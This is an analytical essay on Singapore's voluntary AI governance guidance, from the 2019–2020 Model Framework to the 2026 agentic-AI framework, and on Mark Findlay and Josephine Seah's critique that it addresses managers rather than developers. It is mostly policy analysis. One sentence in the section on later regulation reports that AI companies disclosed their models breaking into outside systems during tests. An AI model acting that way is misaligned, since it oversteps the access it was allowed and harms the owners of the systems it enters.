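# Mark Findlay on Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework

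## Mark Findlay and Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework (the Model Framework) is voluntary guidance for organisations that use artificial intelligence in their products or operations. The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) published the first edition in January 2019 and the second in January 2020. Singapore had no general AI law, and its government hoped the guidance would encourage companies to adopt AI while keeping the public's trust. Mark Findlay, a law professor, worked in Singapore throughout those years. His two main criticisms were that the guidance addressed managers more than the developers who build AI systems, and that ethics without law was not enough.

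### Findlay and the Centre for AI and Data Governance

Findlay came to AI from criminology. He taught law at the University of Sydney for 25 years and directed its Institute of Criminology, according to the British Institute of International and Comparative Law's *Professor Mark Findlay*, and then spent more than a decade at Singapore Management University (SMU). He was deputy director of SMU's Centre for AI and Data Governance when it opened on 24 September 2018. He became director on 1 January 2020, three weeks before the framework's second edition came out, and handed over to Jason Grant Allen three years later, according to *Centre for AI and Data Governance Change of Directorship*, a message to the centre's partners from the law school's dean, Lee Pey Woan. Lee also credits him with founding the AI Ethics Hub 4 Asia. This forum brought AI practitioners together with researchers and policy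 designers, and the centre's *AI Ethics Hub 4 Asia* lists among the forum's outputs a 2020 paper that Findlay wrote with Josephine Seah, a researcher at the centre.

CAIDG and the Model Framework both came out of three initiatives that Singapore announced in June 2018. The Asia Society lists these as an advisory council on the ethical use of AI and data, a PDPC discussion paper for the council to work from, and a research programme on AI governance. The discussion paper became the Model Framework. Singapore Management University (SMU) won the research programme in a competition among Singapore's universities and colleges. SMU's *SMU leverages multi-disciplinary expertise, launches Centre for AI and Data Governance* (2018) puts the five-year grant at $4.5 million, from the National Research Foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency that promotes and regulates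 the digital sector. Part of the centre's job was to support the advisory council.

Findlay's criticism of a state framework therefore came from a state-funded centre. IMDA, one of the funders, was also legally the framework's publisher, because Singapore's data protection statute designates it as the PDPC.

In the first edition of its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019), the PDPC left out legal liability, intellectual property and the effects of AI on jobs and competition, and wrote that Findlay's centre CAIDG "or other relevant forums" would explore them. The second edition has a similar passage.

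SMU merged CAIDG with the Centre for Computational Law in 2024, according to the 2024–2025 yearbook of the SMU Yong Pung How School of Law. The resulting SMU Centre for Digital Law was still running conferences in 2026, with Allen as director. Findlay stayed at SMU as a research fellow until the end of 2023. He is now an honorary professorial fellow at the University of Edinburgh's law school, a distinguished fellow at the British Institute, and a visiting professor at the Technical University of Munich. He also teaches at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok.

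### What the Model Framework asks of a company

The second edition, the PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), distinguishes three parties. "AI solution providers" develop systems, "organisations" deploy them, and "individuals" are the customers. The guidance is for organisations, such as a bank that processes loan applications with AI or a ride-hailing company. Some organisations build their own systems, so they are also providers. The PDPC excludes companies that merely update off-the-shelf software that now contains AI.

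The framework rests on two principles. The first is that organisations that use AI in making decisions should keep the process explainable, transparent and fair. The second is that AI systems should be human-centric, putting human interests, including well-being and safety, first in design, development and deployment. The PDPC concedes that perfect explainability, transparency and fairness are impossible, and asks organisations to strive for them "as far as possible". It turned existing ethical principles into business practices in four areas rather than trying to write new ones.

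The first area is internal governance. A company should fit AI into its existing risk controls, make particular people responsible for each stage of deployment, train them, and ensure that problems reach the right level of management. The PDPC calls the support of senior management and the board crucial. At Mastercard, for example, staff score each proposed AI project for risk, based partly on the data involved and the effect on individuals. High-risk projects go to a Governance Council, whose members include the company's data, privacy and information security chiefs, while low-risk projects go ahead without that review.

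The second area, the level of human involvement, has a method of its own, described below.

The third area, operations management, is the most technical. The PDPC covers where data came from, how good it is, what biases it may contain, and how to train and test a model on separate datasets. It recommends that companies be able to explain how a model reaches its predictions or, failing that, check that it gives consistent results in the same situation. Most of this guidance is loose, and the PDPC accepts that even the essential measures may cost too much to apply to every algorithm. One illustration describes a much stricter standard that a developer can test a model against. pymetrics, a company that assesses job applicants, holds its models to the "four-fifths rule", which requires applicants from a legally protected group to pass at least four-fifths as often as applicants from the majority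 group. If a model passes 50 of 100 men, it must pass at least 40 of 100 women. The rule comes from American employment law, and the PDPC does not require other companies to follow it.

The last area is communication with customers, staff and others the system affects. A company should disclose that it uses AI and consider telling people how a decision affects them and whether they can get it reversed. An explanation can be as simple as a lender telling a rejected applicant that the loan would have gone through if their average debt had been 15% lower. The PDPC also allows companies to stay silent where disclosure would help fraudsters or money launderers, or would expose confidential business information.

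### Choosing how much a human decides

The PDPC describes three degrees of human oversight.

| Approach | What the human does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Makes the decision; the AI only recommends | A doctor considers diagnoses that an AI system suggests, then decides |
| Human over the loop | Supervises, and can step in or adjust the system as it runs | A driver picks one of several routes from a navigation system and changes it on the way |
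| Human out of the loop | Nothing; the AI has full control, with no option to override it | An online shop recommends products automatically |

To choose among them, a company first decides what it wants from the AI, such as lower costs or more consistent decisions. It then considers what harm a wrong decision could do to the person or organisation affected. It rates both the severity and the probability of that harm as high or low, which gives a grid of four cells.

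The PDPC gives the example of an online shop that wants to automate its food recommendations for efficiency, using customers' browsing and past purchases. The harm is a recommendation that does not match what the customer seems to need. This harm is minor because the customer still decides whether to buy. It may be likely or unlikely, depending on how well the system works, but its low severity is enough to justify leaving the human out of the loop. The shop then reviews this decision regularly.

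The answer depends heavily on how the shop defined harm. In the 2019 edition's example, the system might keep promoting sugary drinks to certain customers, and the shop should consider adjusting it to promote them less, given rising concern about diabetes. The regulator cut this in 2020 and kept only a general reminder to reassess the harm as social norms change. That's a pity, because the drinks were the instructive part. Severity is low if harm means an unwanted suggestion, but may well be high if it means damage to the health of someone at risk of diabetes. The grid doesn't settle which meaning the shop should use, and the PDPC leaves that to context.

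By contrast, a wrong medical diagnosis can cause serious injury, even if the system seldom makes one. In the PDPC's example, the doctor stays in the loop and makes the final decision. The AI suggests possible conditions and treatments and has to give the doctor enough information to judge them, such as the factors it used and how much weight it gave each.

Neither edition requires a human in the loop whenever severity is high. Nydia Remolina and Josephine Seah (2019) came close to that rule in *How to address the AI Governance discussion*, a speech they wrote for CAIDG's first director, Goh Yihan, which said that life-and-death situations should "always require a human to make the ultimate call". The PDPC does not assign an approach to each cell of the grid, and in the second edition it adds other considerations: whether the harm is physical, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether a human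 could usefully take part at all. It considers human approval of each decision impractical in driverless vehicles, even though their mistakes can kill. For safety-critical systems, it advises that a person should be able to take control or, where that is impossible, to shut the system down safely.

Two companies show how the method works in practice. Grab, the Singapore ride-hailing company, allocates more than 5,000 trips a minute. It left humans out of the loop because no staff could check them all and it judged that a poor allocation often does little or no harm to life. Here too, the decision depended largely on how harm was defined. Drivers' earnings also depend on who gets which trip, but the factors that the PDPC reports do not include them. Suade Labs, whose software helps financial institutions comply with regulation, keeps a human in the loop because reading the results takes expertise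 and a mistake could cost a client heavily. It uses the over-the-loop approach for tuning the model, because some clients would rather tolerate false alarms and others missed items.

### The second edition and its companions

The Grab and Suade cases were new in 2020. The second edition added company examples to each of the four areas, explained the over-the-loop approach more fully, and introduced measures such as robustness (how well a system copes with errors and bad input) and auditability. It also limited algorithm audits (inspections of how an algorithm operates) to those a regulator requests as part of an investigation.

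The wording became milder in several places. In 2019 the PDPC wrote that organisations "should include some or all" of a list of governance features; in 2020 it wrote that they "may wish to consider" including them. The wording on human control of safety-critical systems changed from "should ensure" to "it would be prudent". These changes didn't affect anyone's legal position, since the guidance was voluntary in both years, but the regulator was moving away from instruction.

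Two companion documents came out on 21 January 2020, according to the PDPC's *Second Edition of Model AI Governance Framework Now Available* (2020). One of them, the Implementation and Self-Assessment Guide for Organisations (ISAGO), is a list of questions, with practical examples, that a company can use to compare its practices with the Model Framework. Singapore developed it with the World Economic Forum, and more than 60 organisations contributed, including Google, Microsoft and DBS Bank, according to IMDA's *AI Governance Initiatives* (2020). The PDPC said that professionals who know AI governance could also use the guide to assess an organisation, but the PDPC did not require any outside check. Singapore's voluntary testing toolkit, AI Verify, came later.

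The other companion, the Compendium of Use Cases, describes how companies of different sizes and sectors put the guidance into practice. It replaced a single healthcare case at the back of the first edition. By then more than fifteen organisations had adopted the Model Framework, according to the government press release on which Marketing-Interactive's *Singapore sets up AI governance initiative to build consumer trust* is based. Mastercard and Suade Labs were among the adopters, and they also contributed to ISAGO and supplied illustrations for the second edition. Their cases are decent evidence that a willing company can use the guidance, but they don't show what less willing companies were doing.

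Data Protection Report's *Singapore updates its Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), a law firm's note on the second edition, states that the Model Framework "is not legally binding". Companies can adopt the parts they find relevant or ignore it entirely, and the Model Framework sets no penalty for doing so. The PDPC warns that adopting the guidance does not excuse a company from current legislation, and does not show that it has met the separate rules for sectors such as finance and healthcare. A company that has followed the guidance gets a modest legal benefit, because it can use that to help show that it handles data accountably, for instance under the Personal Data Protection Act 2012, which is binding.

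## Singapore's case for voluntary guidance

Singapore's officials defend the Model Framework as the right tool for an early stage, and they have not ruled out a general AI law. They argue mainly that companies and regulators should find out what works before Parliament makes any of it binding.

### Guidance first, rules later

Yeong Zee Kin made this argument at length when he was the PDPC's deputy commissioner. In an interview from about 2020 with KAS, a German political foundation, he said that companies had not worked with AI long enough for best practices to form, so governance had to be "voluntary and light-touch for now". He added that a premature law would raise compliance costs and put companies off AI just as they were starting to find uses for it.

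The government made a similar case to its civil servants in Ethos' *Governing AI* (2025), an article in the Civil Service College's journal. It argued that nobody can foresee every risk of a technology that changes this fast, and that any law has to be practical and enforceable. Guidance is easier to correct than law. The PDPC revised the Model Framework after a year, and IMDA issued further frameworks for generative AI in 2024 and for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) in 2026, without needing a vote in Parliament.

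Officials also want companies to help write the guidance. Yeong spoke of policymakers and industry "co-creating" it, and the 60 or more organisations that contributed to ISAGO presumably kept its questions close to what a company can answer. In *Governing intelligence*, Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025) quote other legal scholars who see joint drafting as a way for regulators to understand the technology's limits before they settle on rules. Allen, the lead author, is Findlay's successor at CAIDG.

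Yeong said Singapore had set up CAIDG as part of this plan, to work out how existing laws apply to AI and to explore legal solutions, so that material would be ready when problems arose. Findlay's argument, made while he was at the centre, that ethics needed the backing of law therefore addressed a question the regulator had given the centre to study.

At Davos in 2025, a Bloomberg journalist suggested to Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong that Singapore was "pretty relaxed" about regulating AI. Gan answered that it had "an elaborate code of conduct" and a "very light touch in terms of regulation", according to the policy researcher Manoj Harjani in *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. In Washington in April 2026, Gan said that Singapore wanted the "best of both worlds", meaning governance strong enough to give people confidence and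 enough space for companies to experiment. In MTI's *Transcript of Deputy Prime Minister and Minister for Trade and Industry* (2026), he says that companies first try things out in sandboxes while regulators watch, and that the regulators write rules once practices are "well-established".

That is a sensible order, provided someone can say when the rules begin. In May 2026 the opposition MP Sylvia Lim asked what would turn the guidance on AI agents into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) replied that it would monitor how sectors used agents and adjust the guidance as necessary, but it didn't say what would trigger enforceable standards. Another MP, Alex Yeo, then asked for thresholds. MDDI answered in July that the need for regulation depends on how a technology is deployed, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures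 work. Those factors are reasonable, but a company couldn't use them to predict when its system will come under a binding rule.

By the autumn, ministers were talking more openly about the later stage. After several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests, the digital minister, Josephine Teo, compared AI with civil aviation, where thousands of standards and regulations keep passengers safe. "In time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI," she wrote (Lee Li Ying, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*, 2026). In October, Teo said the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses (CNA, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, 2026).

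### Trust and trade

The case for guidance is also commercial. Gan called trust Singapore's "key strength" and said the country needs enough governance to keep its partners' trust. Yeong made the same point about customers, who have to trust AI before they will use it. On this view, a reputation for responsibility brings in business, and guidance is an inexpensive way to build that reputation.

Harjani puts private investment in Singaporean AI at $7.27 billion between 2013 and 2024, the tenth-highest total of any country. But we can't tell from this total how much the guidance contributed, because half of that period came before the Model Framework and Singapore had other attractions, including a large financial sector and good undersea cables.

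Yeong hoped that Singapore's approach would become "a global reference of what works". Singapore depends on trade, and a shared standard would make it easier to sell products and services that contain AI across borders. Allen and colleagues add a diplomatic reason. Singapore imports most of its technology, and voluntary guidance lets it avoid a direct clash with the United States, the EU or China, which each regulate AI differently.

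The strategy has had some success. In 2024 the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a guide to AI governance. Singapore led the work on it, and its principles are much like the Model Framework's. Singapore and Rwanda also produced an AI handbook for small states. As ASEAN's chair in 2027, Singapore plans to promote common tools for testing AI agents, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026).

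In September 2026 Singapore went beyond guidance and proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, thought it was too late to ask for a pause in development but wanted institutions that could set safeguards and standards (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). A month later Prime Minister Lawrence Wong suggested an international pilot for reporting serious AI incidents (AsiaOne, 2026, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*). A framework convention is a treaty, so Singapore was proposing international law on AI before it had a general AI law at home. The two positions can be reconciled, since a small country that imports AI has little influence over foreign developers on its own.

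### The laws that already apply

Officials reject the claim that AI in Singapore is unregulated. They say a company that uses AI must still obey the laws covering that use, and that Parliament can amend those laws where they fall short. Yeong, by then head of the Singapore Academy of Law, set out this view in *Singapore's twin engine approach to AI regulation* (The Straits Times, 2024) and wrote that it assumes AI is "merely a tool".

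| Area | Law or regulator | Effect on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Personal Data Protection Act 2012 | Limits how companies collect, use and disclose personal data, including to train models |
| Medical devices | Health Sciences Authority | Sets specific requirements for AI devices that makers submit for registration |
| Driverless vehicles | Road Traffic Act and its 2017 rules | Govern trials on public roads |
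| Elections | 2024 amendment on online advertising | Targets digitally generated or manipulated content showing candidates |
| Scams | Online Criminal Harms Act | Lets the police disrupt scams that use AI |
| Sexual extortion | Penal Code | Covers threats to distribute intimate images, including deepfakes |

These laws have real force, so Singapore does not leave AI unregulated. Still, some parts of the official list are weaker than they sound. The list often includes finance, but the best-known document on AI in that sector, the Monetary Authority of Singapore's 2018 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, is guidance. Banks must follow general financial regulation, but that is not the same as a binding rule about AI. In October 2025 MDDI named the Workplace Fairness Act among the laws that cover AI risks, but in July 2026 it still called the Act "upcoming". In the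 meantime, according to Ethos, employers would be accountable for biased results from AI under fair employment guidelines.

Compensation is another weakness. Yeong had suggested that product liability or tort, the law of civil wrongs, might determine who pays when an AI system causes harm. Allen and colleagues point out that Singapore has no product liability statute, so an injured person has to rely on contract, the Sale of Goods Act or tort, and may need to prove that a particular company was careless. That could be hard when one company built the system, another adapted it and a third deployed it.

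Some of the legal changes also loosened the rules for AI. Parliament amended data protection law to let companies reuse personal data for research and business improvement, and copyright law now permits machine learning on copyrighted works that the developer accessed lawfully. Both changes support adoption, as Yeong says. Allen and colleagues suspect that Parliament would have drafted the copyright exception differently if the disputes over generative AI had already begun.

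The government itself admitted in Ethos that dealing with harmful effects is one thing and preventing them through good design "quite another". Medical-device registration checks products before sale, but much of the other law applies after someone has suffered harm. In sectors without such a check, prevention depends heavily on voluntary guidance.

### The framework for generative AI

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, which IMDA set up to develop testing tools with industry, published the Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI in May 2024. Generative AI had brought problems that the 2020 edition hardly touched, such as deepfakes and copyright disputes over training data. The new framework is voluntary, like its predecessor, and covers nine areas: accountability, data, development and deployment, incident reporting, testing, security, the origin of content, safety research, and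 AI for the public good.

Two of the framework's ideas go well beyond the earlier guidance. One is a common format for disclosing a model's data, test results and safeguards, so that users can compare models. Transparency would be stricter for models that could affect national security or society at large. The other idea is no-fault insurance, which would compensate people harmed by AI without making them prove who was to blame. This insurance would help with the liability problem, but the framework only raises it as a possibility.

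Allen and colleagues ask why Singapore needed a separate document. The PDPC had written the Model Framework to suit any kind of AI and had promised to keep updating it, and they argue that needing a special version "somewhat undermines" that generality. The criticism is fair, but it applies more to the original design than to voluntary guidance. IMDA filled the gap about eighteen months after ChatGPT appeared, which is fast compared with legislation.

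### Between the EU AI Act and self-regulation

Singapore's approach is usually contrasted with the EU's AI Act, a single law that sorts AI by risk. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. Its "high-risk" category includes many systems that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or work as part of a medical device. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and show that the system complies before they sell it. Lighter transparency duties include telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. Most other systems, such as spam filters, face few or no new duties, while general-purpose models have separate rules. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

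The Model Framework and EU law differ mainly in who rates the risk. Under the Model Framework, a lender decides for itself how badly a wrong decision could hurt an applicant and how much human oversight to have. In the EU, legislators have already classified credit scoring as high-risk, and a lender can't change that by judging the harm to be less serious.

Yeong argued against basing regulation on a division between high-risk and low-risk AI. He said rules should follow the sector and the effect, because the same image-recognition model might help a shopper find a product or help a driverless car spot a pedestrian. The example is good, but it is weaker against the EU than he implied, because the EU's AI Act also classifies most systems by their intended use. His warning that early laws are hard to put into practice is a better argument. The EU lent weight to it in July 2026 by postponing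 its high-risk duties, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Still, companies selling in Europe now have dates to work towards, unlike companies in Singapore.

Self-regulation, where companies set and police their own standards, is at the opposite pole. Allen and colleagues place Singapore between the two and call its approach "quasi-regulatory", meaning that the government uses non-binding rules to influence what companies do. In the same article, they also write that the Model Framework encourages "industry self-regulation". Both descriptions are partly right, since the state writes the standard but each company decides whether to adopt it and checks its own compliance.

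The authors argue that the government behind this guidance makes it more than self-regulation. Singapore is small, one party has long dominated its politics, and officials prefer to reach consensus with industry but can legislate quickly if that fails. The authors cite crypto assets as a field where the state moved decisively to protect the public. A company that ignores voluntary guidance in Singapore therefore takes a risk it might not take elsewhere. This is probably the best argument for the light-touch approach, although it is hard to test because there is little evidence of the threat of legislation when it works.

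It also makes the model harder to export. Allen and colleagues warn that parts of it may not translate "well (or at all)" to other ASEAN countries, which have very different economies and institutions. If the guidance works because of the state that backs it, a government that copies only the text will benefit much less. This complicates Yeong's hope that the model will become a global reference.

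The article also reports a study in which co-author Luna Campoverde and other researchers compared how six jurisdictions govern generative AI. Singapore did well on model testing and was the only one to cover toxic output fully, but it had gaps in five of fifteen areas, including users' rights and control. The researchers examined what official documents cover, so the study can't show whether companies behave better in one jurisdiction than another.

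### Doubts about the light touch

Harjani accepts that Singapore has won influence through its early work but finds it "unclear" whether existing laws and voluntary guidelines are enough for the riskier uses of AI. He expects trouble from the rivalry between the United States and China and from social harms at home, such as lost jobs. DBS, Singapore's largest bank, said in 2025 that it would cut about 4,000 temporary and contract roles over three years as it brought in AI. Harjani is most concerned about deliberate misuse. He argues that discussions of AI governance dwell on accidental bias, with too little attention to people who try to fool an AI system, such as a face-recognition lock or a driverless car.

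In October 2026, Teo raised a related worry, saying that the leading AI companies' safeguards were insufficient because criminals could download open models and run them without restrictions (Chee, 2026, *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore's multi-layered approach*). The measures she described for organisations were again mostly guidance: fixing known vulnerabilities, watching networks for unusual behaviour and using AI to find weaknesses first. Harjani had predicted that Singapore was unlikely to stay "pretty relaxed". Its tone has changed much more than its legal method.

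Allen answered Harjani's essay with *A difficult act to maintain* (2025), which is more critical than the article he had written with Loo and Luna Campoverde. He calls the light touch "a political and economic settlement" that serves Singapore's place in the world economy by keeping capital and technology flowing, and leaves market actors to build most of the infrastructure. He also attacks the premise that innovation needs protection from the state, noting that decades of public investment, especially by the American military, produced much of today's AI, and that Singapore's own success owes a great deal to state planning.

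Officials would hardly deny the economic motive, since Gan and Yeong both state it openly. Allen's history does more damage to their case because it weakens the assumption that government involvement conflicts with innovation. But public funding and legal duties are different kinds of involvement, and the one-page reply gives no example of a harm that binding rules would have prevented.

Findlay suggests that the rules may need "hardening", sector by sector, as companies deploy AI on an industrial scale. The government has left that option open. MDDI told Parliament in July 2026 that sector guidelines "may not be for compliance at the outset" but give regulators useful feedback for future policy.

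## Whether guidance written for managers reaches developers

Voluntary guidance can change an AI system only if someone who works on that system acts on it. Findlay doubted that this was happening in Singapore. In May 2020, four months after the second edition of the Model Framework came out, Findlay and Seah (2020) argued in *An Ecosystem Approach to Ethical AI and Data Use* that the PDPC had written for company leaders and missed the people who build the software.

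### The argument of the 2020 paper

Most of the paper discusses AI ethics in general, and less than two of its 26 pages cover the Model Framework. Governments and technology companies had responded to public anxiety about AI by publishing ethical principles. Findlay and Seah repeat a cynic's complaint that such principles reach "no further down the value chain than the boardroom or the ministry". They call the Model Framework a "highly regarded" example of this top-down approach.

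The authors object that the PDPC addresses organisations as a whole and expects senior managers to carry out the guidance, but doesn't address the individuals within those organisations who make the decisions. They therefore see the guidance as of little immediate use to the engineers and developers who build the software, or to the people who use it. The PDPC also leaves out discussion within project teams, which the authors consider a good place to start if staff are to take ethical responsibility. They call it an "open question" how well developers had understood the principles, and their conversations with practitioners suggested "reserved uptake", particularly among government bodies. They add in a footnote that even managers seemed to be taking up the guidance more slowly than its promoters had expected.

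It would be embarrassing if the government's own agencies were slow to follow its guidance, but Findlay and Seah give no example. They dropped the remark from the version they presented at a conference that September, where they wrote only of "moderate understanding and reserved uptake".

The conference version also differs on whether the guidance reaches individuals. In May, the authors complained that the PDPC had directed the document at organisations and not at individuals. By September, they were saying that it "has not filtered down" to those individuals. The text largely supports the May complaint. The PDPC's advice on data quality, bias and testing concerns the daily work of engineers, but the PDPC tells organisations to make sure the work gets done. Only evidence from companies can show whether the guidance filtered down.

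One sentence in the May paper mentions two new incentives to adopt the guidance, a "trust mark" certification system and "graduated penalties for non-compliance". Findlay and Seah don't explain either incentive or give a source, and the sentence is missing from the conference version. The Model Framework had no penalties, and certification programmes were still "in the works" in August 2021, according to IMDA's *The building blocks of trustworthy AI* (2021). The sentence is therefore poor evidence that companies ever faced sanctions for ignoring the guidance.

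### What practitioners told the researchers

The evidence comes from a pilot study run from November 2019 to April 2020. The researchers held focus groups and workshops with young designers at a multinational technology company, private consultants, and developers at state-sponsored AI bodies. Some team leaders and management representatives also took part. The conversations moved online when the pandemic began.

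In each conversation, participants first described their own work with AI and data. They then looked at lists of ethical principles and discussed what each one meant and which mattered most in a project. Finally, the researchers asked whether participants felt responsible for ethical design. They also presented hypothetical cases about problems such as bias and unreliable data, to find out what participants would do and what might stop them.

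*Conversations on Ethical AI* (Findlay and Seah, 2020) contains notes from one workshop, held on 2 March 2020 with four practitioners. Two were young, a software engineer at an online marketplace and someone who helped organisations automate routine work. The other two were experienced, one in marketing and data management and the other in banking. The banking specialist had advised on the Monetary Authority of Singapore's AI principles and so knew official guidance well.

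In one of the five hypotheticals, biased data led to unfair law enforcement decisions, and the client refused to identify its existing biases. A participant said that the designer in this situation is "given a black box". The group suggested defining the biases and cleaning them out of the data, or building the system on more abstract data. In another hypothetical, health records were leaked. A participant proposed separating or protecting the private data, but wasn't sure that people would accept this "on a tight timeline".

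None of the four brought up existing software for checking whether a model is fair, such as IBM's fairness tools or Google's What-If Tool. The May paper repeats this observation in the same words, so it probably still describes only these four people. They may have known about the tools but not thought of them during a discussion.

Across the pilot, participants were interested in ethics and thought fairness was important, but were confused about who was responsible for it. Some doubted that ethical problems arose at their stage of the work. One said that just building a model might not involve thinking about ethics, because the work was so far removed from its effects. The vocabulary added to the confusion, and one participant wondered whether "dignity" meant anything that "privacy" didn't already cover.

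Participants also felt short of time, especially when they worked under contract for another company. One said that meeting the terms came first and "there is little room for thinking about ethics". Findlay and Seah thought this pressure would be worse in small companies. A multinational can give up some market share to protect its reputation and can employ staff to work on ethics, whereas a start-up with thin margins may deal with ethics only in a crisis.

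### An objection that changed nothing

One participant described a project for another company that was breaking a protocol for transferring data. The participant raised concerns, but everyone carried on, including the people who had drafted the rules, because nobody had a feasible way to follow the protocol and still meet the contract. The breach did not involve leaking personal data, but the participant concluded that even people who set the rules will often look past them "if push comes to shove".

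This is the most useful evidence in the paper, but it supports the paper's criticism less than it first appears to. The participant knew the rule, recognised the breach and spoke up, so clearer guidance for developers would have added very little. The participant lacked the power to stop the transfer or renegotiate the contract, and that power normally belongs to managers. If anything, the story is a reason to write for managers, as long as the guidance gets them to act on objections. The PDPC did ask companies to make sure that problems reach the right level of management, but in this case the people who wrote the rules already knew about the problem.

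Findlay and Seah reach nearly the same conclusion. They write that a company's stated principles matter less than the ways staff can put them into practice, and they ask whether a developer who raises ethics risks losing their job.

### How far the pilot supports the criticism

The authors promised confidentiality, so they do not disclose how many people took part or which organisations they came from. They did not try to recruit a representative group, and they call any broader application of their findings "speculative, at this stage". Organisations also had to agree to the conversations, and getting their agreement took a lot of time. The pilot may therefore have attracted employers that already cared about ethics, in which case conditions elsewhere could be worse.

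None of the published remarks mentions the Model Framework, which is a bigger problem for the criticism of it. The list of principles at the March workshop came from a survey of AI ethics guidelines. A developer who struggles with "solidarity" on such a list might have no trouble with the PDPC's advice to test a model on separate data. The researchers also didn't compare companies that had adopted the guidance with companies that hadn't, so the pilot can't show whether adoption changed anyone's behaviour. The second edition had been out for only about three months when the pilot ended.

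The findings about pressure are easier to believe because other researchers had reported similar ones. Findlay and Seah cite a 2019 study by Vakkuri and colleagues, who found that developers were aware of ethical problems in their work but that their organisations did not give them adequate tools to address these problems. The pilot is decent evidence that deadlines can keep developers from following good principles, but weak evidence that the Model Framework in particular had failed to reach them.

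### Mutualised responsibility and shared fairness

The authors' remedy is "mutualised responsibility", in which everyone who takes part in a decision about an AI system shares responsibility for making it fair. People are responsible only for decisions they take part in, such as whether to train a model on a doubtful dataset. No manager or ethics officer is the sole judge of fairness, although individuals may still have specific duties. The authors want this to produce "shared fairness", which should spread as one team passes its work to the next.

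Findlay and Seah model their approach on the kampong, a Malay word for village. In the kampong spirit, they write, people share benefits and business is "an etiquette of inclusion". They contrast this with Western ethics based on individual rights and duties, while warning that there is no single Asian culture. The image is attractive but fits supply chains poorly, because villagers expect to deal with each other for years, while a contractor may hand over a model and never see the client again. Findlay and Seah ask how anyone could police shared responsibility once one company has sold a model to another, but leave the question open.

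They chose fairness as the common measure because people understand it intuitively, without having to agree on a definition. That may be enough to start a conversation, but a team needs a definition to test a model. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women meet its requirements. A model that passes exactly those applicants treats equally qualified people alike. But it fails the four-fifths rule that pymetrics uses, which would require it to pass at least 48 women. A team could fully share responsibility and still disagree about whether this model is fair. The authors acknowledge in a footnote that fairness can mean different things in different places, but they don't give a team any rule for choosing a definition.

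They propose moderated conversations like those in the pilot, and forums where staff can raise concerns without seeming disloyal, well before anyone has to become a whistleblower. This grassroots method depends on the consent of top and middle managers, the same people the PDPC was trying to reach, and they may not want to give up power. The authors suggest persuading them that a good ethical reputation helps recruit talented young professionals. They would let managers join some conversations, but they expect junior staff to speak less freely when managers are present.

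The two researchers continued the project with a working paper, *Communicating Ethics across the AI Ecosystem*, dated 29 July 2021, according to CAIDG's *Josephine Seah*. Seah was lead author this time. Her post at the centre ended that month.

### The official answer, from ISAGO to AI agents

Singapore's officials could reply that ISAGO and the company examples had already turned principles into practice. In 2021 IMDA was still describing the Model Framework as a set of "implementable measures". The reply is partly convincing, because a project team can work through ISAGO's questions. But ISAGO is a guide for organisations, and the ones that contributed to it did not necessarily send engineers. As an alternative, Findlay and Seah point to a fairness checklist that Madaio and colleagues designed with AI practitioners, learning in the process what practitioners needed.

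IMDA addressed this question much better in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which it published in January, expanded on 20 May and updated on 5 June. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, call it the first governance framework in the world specifically for AI agents. IMDA still writes for organisations, but it now identifies groups of people inside them and suggests what each group should do.

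| Group | Who belongs to it | What they might be responsible for |
|---|---|---|
| Key decision makers | Board members, executives, department leaders | Permitted uses, limits on data access, how staff escalate problems |
| Product teams | Product managers, designers, AI and software engineers | Design, development, testing before launch, monitoring afterwards, educating users |
| Cybersecurity teams | Security officers, penetration testers | Basic safeguards, threat modelling, regular simulated attacks |
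| Users | Employees who use agents in their work | Responsible use, training, reporting faults |

The company examples are also closer to an engineer's work. Dayos, a business software company, scored each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. Its agent now handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer has to approve. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. These rules specify how much a human decides in each case, which the 2020 grid left open, and an engineer can follow them.

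Ant International, a payments company, is trying out a tool that lets staff describe step by step, in plain language, what an agent should do. Software then converts the description into code. Compliance officers and product managers can read and edit the same text. Findlay and Seah had hoped for a "third space" that would connect the working language of developers with the language of ethical principles. Ant's tool comes fairly close, although the company uses its agents for jobs like data quality and cybersecurity and is not mainly concerned with ethics.

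When work involves more than one company, IMDA advises organisations to specify in their contracts who is responsible for matters such as security, performance and data protection, and to require suppliers to disclose what their agents can do and how they handle data. If gaps remain, it advises organisations to reconsider whether the deployment is worth the risk. This is a more practical answer than the kampong to what happens after one company sells a model to another. It might not have helped the participant who objected to the data transfer, because people broke the protocol to meet the contract. To prevent that, someone has to check before signing that the team can meet the contract while following the rules.

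IMDA and the two researchers differ on how to assign responsibility. IMDA warns that accountability becomes diffuse when many parties are involved with an agent, and wants organisations to define each party's role clearly. PwC Singapore does this for a system that drafts sections of internal reports. One person owns the use case and answers for it, a risk team advises on controls, a development team builds and monitors the system, and users check every draft before relying on it. The pilot had found confusion about who was responsible for ethics, which a clear division of duties probably addresses better than shared responsibility would. But it does less for a developer who objects to a project, because the duties IMDA suggests for product teams do not include challenging or halting one, and IMDA leaves the escalation process to senior decision makers.

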